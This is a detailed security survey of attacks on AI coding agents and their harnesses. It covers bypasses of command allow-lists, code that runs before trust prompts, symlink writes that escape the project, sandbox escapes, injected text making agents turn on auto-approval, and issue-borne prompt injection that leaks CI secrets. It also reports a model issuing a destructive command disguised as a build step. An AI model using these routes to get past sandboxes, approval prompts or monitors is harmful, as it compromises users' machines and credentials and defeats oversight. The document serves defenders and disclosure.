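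Anthropic responded to RyotaK's report by listing the arguments it permits instead of those it forbids. This is safer because an option that nobody thought of now leads to a prompt. Anthropic's *How we approach security* also describes requiring approval for a suspicious command even if the user has already allowed it. Yet the CVELogic list contains six more misjudged commands, which Anthropic fixed in versions 1.0.105 to 2.0.74. A list of permitted arguments works only if the harness splits a command into the same parts as the shell does, which is difficult because shells have accumulated decades of rules for splitting commands.

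Other agents have the same problem. *GuardFall*, by the security company Adversa AI, examined 11 open-source agents in May 2026 and found ten exploitable. Some did not check commands, and others relied on a container that users can turn off. Three compared the raw text of a command with a list of dangerous patterns, and in one of these, Goose, 22 of 23 test commands got through. The full attack also needed a model that would issue the command and a mode that runs commands without asking the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the tests, refused a plain request to delete files but often issued the same command when it appeared to be a routine build step.

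The exception was Continue, whose check does much more of the shell's own work:

- It splits the command into words as the shell would.
- It asks the user about any command that contains a variable.
- It examines commands nested inside other commands.
- It asks before passing text to a program that could execute it.
- It refuses some destructive commands outright.

In Continue's editor extension, none of 21 attempted bypasses ran without an approval prompt. In the command-line version with its `--auto` option, 18 of 24 dangerous commands ran or would have run, because that mode discards the "ask the user" verdict. A better parser therefore helps only if a user is present to answer the approval prompt.

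Lists that users write themselves do even worse. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. They had a language model look for other commands with the same effect, then ran those commands in a sandbox to confirm that they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps. One project had blocked six commands that print `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, but a command that copies or compares files could also display them. A list aimed at specific operations would need an average of 217 more commands to close its gaps. Chen and Lin studied only operations on files, so their results may not hold for lists meant to stop network access.

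Chen and Lin also found a gap in auto mode. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands, including Python and Bash, that must go to the classifier even if one of the user's allow rules matches them. The list omitted `awk`, a text-processing tool that can start a shell, so an allow rule for `awk` would have let almost any command run without review. They reported this to Anthropic. In any agent, broad allow rules are risky for tools that can start other programs, such as `awk`, `find` and `git`.

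During such an attack, the user sees no prompt, and the session shows what looks like a routine text command. The operating system's process records are more useful because they can show unusual events, such as `sort` or `man` starting a shell, or an agent's command writing to the file that the shell loads at startup. A detection rule based on these events is harder to evade than one that searches the command's text, because a text search repeats the harness's mistake of relying on that text.

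**The sandbox setting limits the damage, but it is off by default in Claude Code.** It restricts what a command can do, however the command is written. When turned on with its default limits, it should have stopped attacks using CVE-2026-24053 from writing outside the project, and it makes a stolen password harder to send to a new server. A misread command could still change the project's own files.

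### Code that runs before the trust prompt is answered

When Claude Code starts in a folder, it loads settings, starts MCP servers and collects information from Git. If it does any of this before the user has decided whether to trust the folder, it can follow a stranger's instructions even without prompt injection.

Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point found two such flaws, which they describe in *Caught in the Hook* (2026). Exploiting CVE-2025-59536 took only two files in a repository. One, `.mcp.json`, defines the project's MCP servers and contains the command that starts each one, which can be any command. The other, `.claude/settings.json`, can approve all those servers in advance. When a developer started Claude Code in the folder, the command ran immediately. In the researchers' test, it opened the calculator on top of the trust prompt, which they had not yet answered.

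From version 1.0.111, MCP servers wait for the user's answer. The CVE's description, as Tenable (2025) reproduces it, gives the cause as "a bug in the startup trust dialog implementation" and doesn't mention either file, so a defender who wants to search repositories for the attack needs the researchers' post.

A project's settings file can also set environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Under CVE-2026-21852, if a repository set this variable to an attacker's server, Claude Code sent several requests there, each with the user's API key, before the user had answered the trust prompt.

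The GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists this flaw's severity as 6.3, or medium. That looks low, because one developer's key could expose the files of everyone in the workspace. Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key to reach the files that a team shares in its Anthropic workspace. Anthropic's interface doesn't let users download uploaded files, so the two asked Claude to copy one and downloaded the copy.

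Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65, but accounts of the fix differ. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* instead reports that Anthropic blocked the setting in project files. If Donenfeld and Vanunu are right, the variable might still redirect traffic once the user accepts the prompt, so searching unfamiliar repositories for it is worthwhile even on an updated machine.

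With CVE-2026-40068, a repository borrowed the trust that the user had given to another folder. Git's worktree feature lets a developer keep several working folders for one repository, and a small file called `commondir` records where their shared data is. Claude Code used this file in deciding whether it should trust a folder but did not check that the contents were genuine. The attack had three steps:

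1. The attacker writes the path of a folder that the victim already trusts into `commondir`, and adds a hook to the repository's settings.
2. The victim clones the repository and starts Claude Code in it.
3. Claude Code treats the folder as trusted, skips the trust prompt and runs the hook.

The attacker has to know or guess a trusted path, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026). That would be easier for a colleague, or anyone who knows where a company's developers keep their projects, than for a stranger. The flaw existed only from version 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, so machines still running an earlier version were not affected.

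Anthropic has often blocked one way of running a command too early while others still worked. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* identifies `git status` as the Git command that version 2.0.34 stopped running too early. A repository's Git settings can name a program for that command to start. Nizry, who works at the software company Sonar, then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands too early, and got the same result through one of them. Version 2.0.71 blocked that method as well. CVE-2026-33068 followed a few months later. It let a repository select a permission mode that made Claude Code skip the trust prompt, according to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7*.

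Cursor's command-line agent had a comparable flaw in the summer of 2026. A cloned repository could run any command before the agent asked whether the user trusted the repository, and the command could run outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor fixed the early execution within three days but classed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

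A new process that the agent starts before the user types anything can be a sign of an attack. Agents also start Git and MCP servers for legitimate reasons, so Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) recommends checking the process's parent, location on disk, working folder and timing together. Redirected traffic appears as a connection to an unfamiliar server when the agent should be contacting its vendor. Anyone who finds such a connection should replace the API key.

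Updating matters more here than any setting because the code runs before the user can refuse it. Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't help because MCP servers and hooks start outside it. The best protection is to open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable container or virtual machine that holds no valuable credentials.

### What a "yes" to the trust prompt covers

Vendors accept that running a project's code before the user answers is a bug. They disagree with researchers about what may happen afterwards.

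In July 2025 Donenfeld and Vanunu put a hook in a project's settings that would open the calculator at the start of a session. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected it to ask again before running the hook. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the prompt. Anthropic treated the prompt's wording as the vulnerability. Its September 2025 advisory, reproduced by the GitLab Advisory Database, has a score of 8.8, and the fix in version 1.0.87 was a clearer warning. By the time the two researchers tested MCP servers, the prompt included an explicit warning that commands in `.mcp.json` might run.

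Adversa AI reported in TrustFall in May 2026 that version 2.1 had removed that warning. The new prompt asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP servers, and it no longer offers the option to trust the folder but leave its servers off. Adversa AI tested version 2.1.129 with the same pair of files as in CVE-2025-59536. As soon as the user pressed Enter, the repository's server started, with access to everything in the user's account. Claude Code's separate prompt for MCP servers did not appear, because the repository's settings had already approved them.

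Three other command-line agents also started a project's servers once the user accepted, but their prompts gave different amounts of information:

| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a safeguard is meant to stop. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's entire configuration. By that reasoning, TrustFall is not a vulnerability because its code runs after the user consents, unlike CVE-2025-59536, a vulnerability that let code run before consent. Adversa AI records no replies from the other three vendors. It had come to see the behaviour as a shared convention that it thought no single vendor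 could fix.

There is better evidence that the vendors agree on a related question, whether trust should last when the files change. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes reports that the security firm sent to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. If someone put a new command in a trusted project's configuration, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI would run it after the next `git pull` without asking again. All three companies closed the reports as not a bug. Anthropic went further in a reply quoted in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), saying that trust extends to branches the user checks out later and that a malicious pull request to a trusted repository is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

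The vendors have a reasonable case, because a developer who trusts a project will probably build it and run its tests, which executes its code anyway. OpenAI also argued that asking again after each change would cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's experiment with the planted command supports that concern, since refusals fell as prompts accumulated.

Adversa AI argues that users can't give informed consent to something the prompt leaves out, though it doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the line. The word "here" suggests the project folder, but an MCP server can read access keys and other projects anywhere in the account. Adversa AI also considers the warnings inconsistent. If a project's settings specify the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code shows a red warning with "No, exit" preselected. It shows no such warning for an MCP server, even though the server starts without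 any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

Mindgard objects to trust that never expires. Anyone who joins a project after the user has approved it inherits that trust, as does anyone who steals a contributor's access token. Reviewers can easily miss one changed word in a configuration file. Mindgard answers the concern about prompt fatigue by noting that these files rarely change, so most users would seldom see the additional prompt.

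Anthropic and Mindgard both cite Microsoft's editor VS Code. Anthropic is right that VS Code's Workspace Trust does not ask again when new content arrives. But VS Code confirms MCP servers separately, and according to its documentation, which Mindgard quotes, the user must confirm a server again when its configuration changes. VS Code's behavior therefore supports Anthropic on folders and Mindgard on MCP servers. Codex has since partly adopted repeat confirmation. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex has, since version 0.129.0, stored a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipped any new or changed hook until the user reviews it. The fingerprint doesn't cover the script that a hook runs, and Codex doesn't require this review for project MCP servers.

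The researchers have the better argument about the wording. In its own 2025 advisory, Anthropic accepted that a prompt can be a vulnerability because it explains too little. The current text does mention executing files, but it is less informative than the previous version. How far trust should extend is a harder question, and defenders shouldn't wait for the answer. As long as vendors regard the behaviour as intended, it will have no CVE or fixed version, and scanners won't flag it.

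For Claude Code, Adversa AI recommends a managed settings file, which an administrator installs outside any repository and which overrides the project's settings. The file should set `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to false, limit `enabledMcpjsonServers` to servers the company has approved, and lock the contents of `permissions.allow`, which a project can use to approve tool calls in advance. An administrator can test the policy with a repository whose MCP server only opens the calculator.

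These settings do not block every attack. Datadog Security Labs got Claude Code to run a program from a trusted repository by changing `PATH`, the variable that determines where the system looks for commands. When Claude Code called Git at startup, it ran a fake Git from the repository instead. A disposable environment limits the damage from both attacks.

The Claude Code screen looks normal while a hostile MCP server runs, but the process records show a long-running child of the agent whose command matches an entry in the `.mcp.json` of a recently cloned folder. In repositories they already trust, developers should check a stranger's branch for changes to `.mcp.json` and to the `.claude`, `.codex` and `.gemini` folders before opening it in an agent. If a machine has already run Claude Code in an untrusted repository without these limits, Adversa AI advises replacing every credential the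 machine could reach, because the agent's logs may contain no trace of the attack.

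## Attacks that write outside the project or change the agent's settings

Coding agents edit files often, so most harnesses check edits less strictly than commands, and many agents write inside the project folder without asking. But some files contain instructions that another program will later carry out. An attacker who gets the agent to write to one of these files can run code without needing approval for a command.

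### How writing a file can amount to running code

When a Mac user opens a terminal window, the zsh shell runs every line of `.zshrc`, a file in the home folder. Any line an agent adds to that file will run the next time the user opens a terminal. Windows similarly runs the programs in its Startup folder at each log-in.

Another target is `.ssh/authorized_keys`, a list of cryptographic keys whose holders can log in to the machine remotely without a password. An attacker who adds a key can log in as the developer if the machine accepts SSH connections and the attacker can reach it over the network. Many servers and cloud workstations meet those conditions, but most laptops don't, so the shell's start-up file is probably the more dangerous target on a laptop.

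Files inside the project can be just as useful to an attacker. *Bad Vibes*, a conference talk by two Palo Alto Networks researchers (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), points to the agent's own configuration, such as its list of MCP servers, and to Git's settings. One Git setting names a program that watches the folder for changes, and editors based on VS Code start that program immediately. Cursor before version 2.5 protected these Git files so poorly that a hijacked agent could write to them. The security company Intruder lists this flaw as CVE-2026-26268, with a score of 9.9. A harness can't forbid all writes to the project, so it has to protect such files individually.

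On Windows, an attacker may be able to run a program without using a settings file. In *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), of the security company Cymulate, found that text in a README could lead Cursor's command-line agent to write a working program into the project without asking. If the program was named `npx.exe`, Cursor later ran it instead of the real npx, a tool for running JavaScript packages, because it searched the project folder first. This happened once the user had restarted the agent and typed any request. Cursor closed the report as "Informative", and the flaw was still there when the researchers published it.

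These attacks are hard to trace because the attacker's code may start days after the edit shown in the agent's log. It may start from a terminal or an editor, with no obvious connection to the agent.

### GhostApproval: a prompt that names the wrong file

A symbolic link, or symlink, is an entry in a folder that points to a file somewhere else. A program that writes to the link changes the file it points to. Git stores symlinks along with ordinary files, so anyone who clones a repository gets its links too. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, which the cloud security company published on 8 July 2026, describes an attack that worked in some form against six coding agents:

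1. The attacker creates a repository containing a link called `project_settings.json`, which points to `authorized_keys` in the victim's home folder. The README says that setting up the project requires adding a certain line to `project_settings.json`. That line is the attacker's SSH key.
2. The victim clones the repository and asks the agent to follow the README.
3. The agent asks to edit `project_settings.json`. The name suggests a harmless file in the project, so the victim agrees.
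4. The operating system follows the link, and the key ends up in `authorized_keys`.

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified `project_settings.json` as a link to Claude's own settings, but the approval prompt showed only an edit under that name.

The table shows what each product displayed and how its vendor had responded by the day of publication. All dates are in 2026.

| Product | Reported | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
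|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 February | A prompt naming the link | Rejected on 15 February; later versions warn the user |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | A prompt naming the link | Fixed on 22 May; CVE undecided |
| Cursor | 27 February | A proposed edit naming the link | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | An Undo button, after the write | Fixed on 27 May; CVE-2026-12958 |
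| Windsurf | 2 March | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged on 23 June; no fix |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Nothing | Acknowledged on 24 February; no fix |

A more accurate approval prompt would have been enough for the first three products, but it would not have helped in Amazon Q Developer or Windsurf, which changed the file before the user could object. Augment also followed links when reading files. When asked about access keys in the project, it opened a file of fake Amazon credentials outside the project and displayed them in the chat.

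Amazon's fix is in version 1.69.0 of the language server, a background component of the editor plugin. The server updates itself unless a company's network blocks the download, and reloading the editor triggers the update. An inventory that records only the plugin's version could therefore miss a machine where the update failed.

Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic made a similar argument about the trust prompt, but it is weaker here because the user was deciding about one particular write, and the prompt named a different file from the one Claude Code would change. Amazon, Cursor and Google all treated the same behaviour as a vulnerability.

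Wiz noticed that Claude Code versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning after an internal review, in version 2.1.32, which shipped on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. This seems to conflict with Wiz's results, which list 2.1.42 as the affected version, because that version should already have had the warning. The early warning may have missed this kind of link, or Wiz may have made its recordings on an older version. Neither company explains the difference, so 2.1.173 is the safer minimum.

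### Writes that escape a sandbox

At least one other sandbox, like Claude Code's, does not cover the agent's editing tool. An attacker can also try to overwrite the program and settings files that enforce a sandbox.

By default, Cursor 2 ran terminal commands in a sandbox without asking for approval. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two sandbox escapes that Cato AI Labs found. In both, the user makes an ordinary request, and the agent reads hostile text in a search result or in data from an MCP server.

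In CVE-2026-50548, Cursor's sandbox let a command write to the folder it ran in, and the model could choose that folder through an optional parameter. Cursor made the chosen folder writable without checking it. An attacker could therefore inject text instructing the model to choose the folder containing `cursorsandbox`, the program that enforces the sandbox, and overwrite that program. Later commands then ran without a sandbox. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) gives the same example.

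CVE-2026-50549 concerns the editing tool. Before writing, Cursor followed any symlinks in the path to check that the real destination was inside the project. If it couldn't determine the destination, because the target didn't exist or Cursor lacked permission to read the path, it checked the link's own location instead, so a link inside the project passed. An attacker could have the agent create such a link, make its path unreadable and write through it, again to `cursorsandbox`.

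Cursor rejected both reports on 23 February 2026, four days after receiving them. It argued that its threat model didn't include misuse of MCP servers, even standard integrations for well-known products. Cato AI Labs appealed to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0 on 2 April but didn't confirm the symlink fix until 1 June.

Wiz also uses the number CVE-2026-50549 for its GhostApproval attack on Cursor, which differs from Ravia's. In Wiz's attack, the link arrives with the repository and the user clicks Accept, whereas in Ravia's the agent creates the link and writes through it without approval. MITRE's official record, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), describes only Ravia's. Cursor probably treated the two reports as one weakness and gave it one number, because both attacks make the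 editor write through a link to a place outside the project. A tracker needs only one entry for both, with 3.0 as the fixed version. Wiz dates the fix to 5 June, but that was when Cursor announced the CVE, two months after version 3.0 came out.

Ravia scores both flaws 9.8, and the official records list 9.3 under the newer version of CVSS. CISA judged that an attacker could automate the attacks, which it had not concluded about the `sed` flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2026-25723).

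On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, a program that restricts which files a process can see and change. According to MITRE (2026), the sandbox made `.claude/settings.local.json` read-only but didn't protect `.claude/settings.json` if that file didn't exist when the session began. Hostile code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and put a hook in it. The hook would then run outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code.

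This is CVE-2026-25725, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.2. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25725* scores it 10.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. GCVE's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) lists the components of the lower score, which takes into account the special conditions an attack needs, presumably including the missing file.

Anthropic rejected GhostApproval, but it has published an advisory about another symlink flaw. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes how a process inside the sandbox could create a symlink to a place outside the project. When Claude Code's editing tool later wrote to a path within that symlink, it followed the symlink because the tool runs outside the sandbox. The mechanism resembles GhostApproval's, but this flaw let code escape the sandbox, whereas in GhostApproval Anthropic could argue that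 the user had approved the write.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most agents they examined, like Cursor, fell back on the original path when they couldn't resolve a link. They also found that some sandboxes on Macs protected a settings file but not the folder around it. Hostile code could create a folder containing its own settings file, then give it the name of the folder the agent uses.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported 13 sandbox escapes in five products, and only one got a CVE. Another 43 reports about file access led to nine CVEs, some of them not yet public. None of those nine came from the six file-access reports for Claude Code or the six for Codex. They say that most of the large vendors fixed the bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers.

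### Agents that change their own settings

In the summer of 2025, GitHub Copilot could edit any file in a VS Code project without approval, including the project's settings. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how an attacker could use this by placing instructions in a source file, web page or GitHub issue. Following those instructions, Copilot added one line to `.vscode/settings.json` that turned on `chat.tools.autoApprove`, an experimental setting that switched off every confirmation. The change took effect immediately, so Copilot's next command ran without a prompt.

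The blog's author reported this on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking the problem and fixed it in August as CVE-2025-53773. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the official record, which describes the flaw as command injection and lists only Visual Studio 2022. The demonstration used VS Code, which is a different product. Someone who read only the record would not learn which file to watch and might conclude that VS Code was safe.

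Ari Marzouk, a security researcher who independently found the Copilot flaw, then looked for similar problems in many products. Marzouk's survey, IDEsaster, focused on the editor underneath each agent. Editors have long had features that settings can trigger to fetch a file or start a program, and agent vendors had treated them as safe because they were old. Marzouk combined those features with a prompt injection and a tool call that needed no approval.

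After six months, the survey had produced more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVEs, as The Hacker News (2025) reported in December. The products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said that several of the attacks worked in every AI editor tested. Three editor features stand out in the report:

- **Remote schemas.** A JSON file can name a web address that describes its format, and the editor fetches that address automatically. The agent reads a secret and writes a JSON file, and the editor's request carries the secret to the attacker's server.
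- **Program locations.** Editor settings can say where to find Git or a PHP checker. The agent changes the location to a hostile program in the project, and the editor runs it.
- **Workspace files.** A `.code-workspace` file can override the settings of several project folders at once, which again leads the editor to run the attacker's code.

The attacks through program locations and workspace files work only if the agent can write files without asking, which was the default inside the project. Requiring approval for edits would have given the user a chance to stop them. A sandbox for shell commands would not stop the schema attack, because the editor makes the request and no command runs. Anthropic handled the schema and program-location attacks on Claude Code with a security warning instead of a CVE.

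Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, has repeatedly had this kind of flaw. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes one found in July 2025, on the day Amazon released the editor. The agent could approve all shell commands by editing `.vscode/settings.json`, or start a hostile MCP server by editing `.kiro/settings/mcp.json`. The post records a fix in version 0.1.42 within three weeks, and no CVE.

In February 2026, Kalendarov and colleagues reported that Kiro could still write `.vscode/tasks.json`, which lists tasks that the editor can run and which can be set to start whenever the user opens the folder. The trust prompt did not prevent this attack, because the injection can come after the user has answered the prompt. VS Code, which Kiro is built on, already restricted its own agent's access to such files. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) says that version 0.11 fixed the flaw and that no workaround exists.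 Kiro now asks before changing such files.

Nine days after that report, the security company Intezer opened another report. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes how invisible text on a web page led Kiro to add an MCP server to the settings file in the user's home folder. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning that the file had changed, but it loaded the new settings whatever the user answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts. Amazon said in April that it had deployed a fix, and Fishbein confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. This flaw has no CVE either.

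Embrace The Red had advised Amazon to move sensitive options out of the project and into the user's profile. Fishbein's attack shows that moving them isn't enough if the agent can write to the profile without approval.

One agent's settings can also affect another agent. Before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run hooks from `.claude/settings.local.json`, a Claude Code settings file, without dedicated approval. According to Exploit Intel's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration*, the hook ran outside Cursor's sandbox when the agent finished its turn. So a company that uses only Cursor still has a reason to watch Claude Code's files.

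### File paths worth watching

The table lists the targets of these attacks. Paths starting with `~` are in the user's home folder, and other paths are inside the project.

| Path | What a hostile change can do |
|---|---|
| `~/.zshrc`, `~/.zshenv`, `~/.bashrc` | Run commands whenever a shell starts |
| `~/Library/LaunchAgents` on a Mac, the Startup folder on Windows | Start a program at log-in |
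| `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` | Let the attacker log in remotely |
| The agent's program files, such as `cursorsandbox` | Switch off the sandbox |
| `~/.kiro/settings/mcp.json`, `.kiro/settings/mcp.json`, `.cursor/mcp.json`, `.mcp.json` | Start an MCP server |
| `.claude/settings.json`, `.claude/settings.local.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | Add hooks or MCP servers, or loosen permissions |
| `.vscode/settings.json`, `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.idea/workspace.xml`, `*.code-workspace` | Approve commands, or make the editor run a program |
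| `.git/config`, `.git/hooks` | Make Git or the editor run a program |
| `git.exe`, `npx.exe` or `where.exe` in the project folder | Replace the real program on Windows |

An agent rarely has a good reason to write to the paths in the first four rows, so any such write should be investigated immediately. Developers do ask agents to edit project settings, so what an edit changes matters more there than whether one occurred. Alarms for these paths (covered in a later section) should include files that don't exist yet, because CVE-2026-25725 depended on a missing file.

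A monitor should record where a write actually landed, because matching file names as text is not enough. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman got past several agents' lists of protected files by changing capital letters, by using the short file names that Windows keeps for old programs, or by renaming the parent folder, editing the file and renaming the folder back. Before opening an unfamiliar repository in an agent, a developer can list its symlinks and delete any that lead outside the project. A disposable container also helps if it has no access to the real home folder.

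## Attacks on agents that run in automated build pipelines

Many software projects have a build pipeline, a set of jobs that a server runs automatically to test, package and release the code. On GitHub, the usual tool is GitHub Actions. A workflow file in the repository lists the steps to run when a certain event occurs, such as a new issue or pull request. GitHub runs those steps on a temporary machine called a runner. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply ready-made steps, called actions, that start their coding agents. Projects use these agents to sort issues, review pull requests and write small fixes.

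Nobody sits at a runner to answer approval prompts, so any command the harness accepts will run. On a public project, any GitHub user can write the issue that the agent reads. The runner also holds secrets, typically a key for the model and a GitHub token that may be able to change the repository, and sometimes credentials for publishing packages or managing cloud servers. GitHub deletes its runners after each job, so attackers gain little by editing start-up files and target the secrets instead.

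### How a stranger's issue reached Anthropic's secrets

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their vendors' own public repositories, using the vendors' default configurations. Meged presented the results at the Black Hat USA conference on 5 August 2026. An attacker could run code on Anthropic's and Google's runners by opening an issue from an account with no rights in the repository, according to the Thai security company Cyber Elite (2026). At OpenAI, such an issue let the attacker take control of the agent's next run.

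Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes the general sequence:

1. A stranger posts what looks like a tidy bug report, with a few shell commands in it.
2. The post starts the workflow, which passes the text to the agent.
3. The model requests the commands, and the harness approves them because they look safe.
4. The agent publishes the output in the same thread, where the stranger can read it.

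Approving a harmless-looking command and posting an answer to an issue are each reasonable, but together they let a secret out. Meged found the same kind of mistake in all three products: one part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part used it in a way the first did not account for.

In Claude Code, the first route went through Git. The harness ran 23 checks on each command, but first removed any text in single quotes. That is correct for Bash, which treats such text as plain characters. But `git push` has an option that names a program to run, so a hostile value in quotes passed every check. RyotaK's eight bypasses exploited similar differences between how the harness and the receiving program read a command.

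Anthropic responded by taking Bash away from the agent. Meged then extracted secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). After Anthropic fixed that too, Meged found a third route through Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

The third route is CVE-2026-54316. Anthropic had approved all of huggingface.co in advance for WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, so any page on the site opened without a permission prompt, including pages in an attacker's own repositories. A workflow's `--allowedTools` setting, which is supposed to limit the agent's tools, did not prevent this, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads and publishes the totals. Injected text could make the agent request files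 in a pattern that spelled out an API key one character at a time, and the attacker could read the key from the totals. Meged told Help Net Security that the attack needed no connection to an attacker's server, no writes and no logs.

The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Intruder lists two severity scores for it, 6.0 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.1 under CVSS 3.1. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the scores also rest on different assumptions. The lower score assumes that a user is involved and that the attacker can only read data, while the higher one assumes that no user is involved and that the attacker can also change data. The higher score fits a pipeline better, since no user is present and a stolen GitHub token may let the attacker change the code.

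### What each fix to Claude Code was worth

Other researchers were breaking Claude Code's GitHub Action in the same months:

- **January 2026.** RyotaK reported a way around the check on who may start the agent. GMO Flatt Security, RyotaK's employer, explains that one of the action's two modes did not verify that a human account had triggered it. Anthropic fixed the core of the problem within four days and continued to strengthen the action through the spring, up to version 1.0.94, according to The Hacker News (2026).
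- **12 February.** Tenable reported that the action loaded files from a pull request's branch and automatically approved every MCP server in them. Once someone with sufficient rights triggered the agent on that pull request, for example with a comment, the attacker's server started with access to all the workflow's secrets. Version 1.0.78 fixed this.
- **5 June.** Microsoft (2026) reported that the action could expose workflow secrets when the agent processed untrusted text from GitHub. The cause was Claude Code's file-reading tool, which had looser limits than its shell commands, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*. Version 2.1.128 of Claude Code fixed it.
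- **17 June.** Anthropic's advisory on the Hugging Face route appeared, by which time Anthropic had also closed Meged's two earlier routes. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the CVE record to 23 June.
- **18 June.** Someone published a GitHub repository described as a lab for reproducing the Hugging Face flaw, a day after the advisory and seven weeks before Meged's talk.

In RyotaK's attack, the agent would read its own environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, and post them in the issue. These included credentials for requesting an OIDC token, a short-lived proof of the workflow's identity. The attacker could exchange that token for one with full write access to the repository, as The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains. Anthropic's repository for the action ran the same vulnerable workflow,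 so an attacker could have planted code in the action itself, which thousands of other projects download.

A smaller version of this happened in February. According to trackr.live, which cites The Hacker News and RyotaK, attackers compromised a Claude Code workflow belonging to Cline, an open-source coding agent. They stole the token used to publish Cline's npm package and released a malicious version 2.3.0, which stayed up for about eight hours. By contrast, CISA had seen no exploitation of either CVE from Novee's research when Cyber Elite summarised it in August.

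Anthropic acted quickly at least once, and each fix stopped the attack it was written for. But a project that installed every fix on the day of its release was still vulnerable to the next attack, and each fix helped Meged find that attack. "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved," Meged told Help Net Security. Anthropic paid a bounty in every round, and Meged thinks that paying for each bypass separately lets a vendor treat one structural weakness as a series of unrelated bugs. Novee sells AI penetration testing and benefits from that view. Still, three other teams found holes in the same action within about five months, so isolated mistakes seem an unlikely explanation.

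All these attacks targeted credentials on the runner. If a workflow holds few credentials, an attacker can steal little from it, even with a method that nobody has published yet.

### Gemini CLI: code that ran before the sandbox

CVE-2026-12537, the more severe of Novee's two CVEs, let an attacker run a command directly on the runner without prompt injection. Gemini CLI launches a container to start its sandbox, and it read settings for that launch from `.gemini/.env` in the working folder. A specially written file could insert a command into the launch, and the command ran before the sandbox existed. Training a model to resist prompt injection can't help, because the attack is over before the model receives its first task. Novee (2026) describes the exploit as deterministic, meaning it works the same way every time.

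Meged also tested the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for workflows that read untrusted text. The configuration included a list of permitted tools, but Gemini CLI checked this list only when it registered its tools at startup, not when the model requested one. With the `--yolo` option, which approves every request automatically, the agent could therefore run commands that the list was meant to block.

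Google had tried to protect secrets by removing them from the environment of the commands that the agent ran. But the agent's own process still had them, and on Linux one process can often read another's environment through the `/proc` folder. Witts reports that Meged got the secrets this way. trackr.live reports that Microsoft's attack on Claude Code used the same folder.

In *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, researchers at Pillar Security combined the tool-list flaw with a leaked credentials file to get from a public GitHub issue to Editor access on a Google Cloud project. When a workflow has cloud credentials, an attack on the repository can therefore spread to the company's servers.

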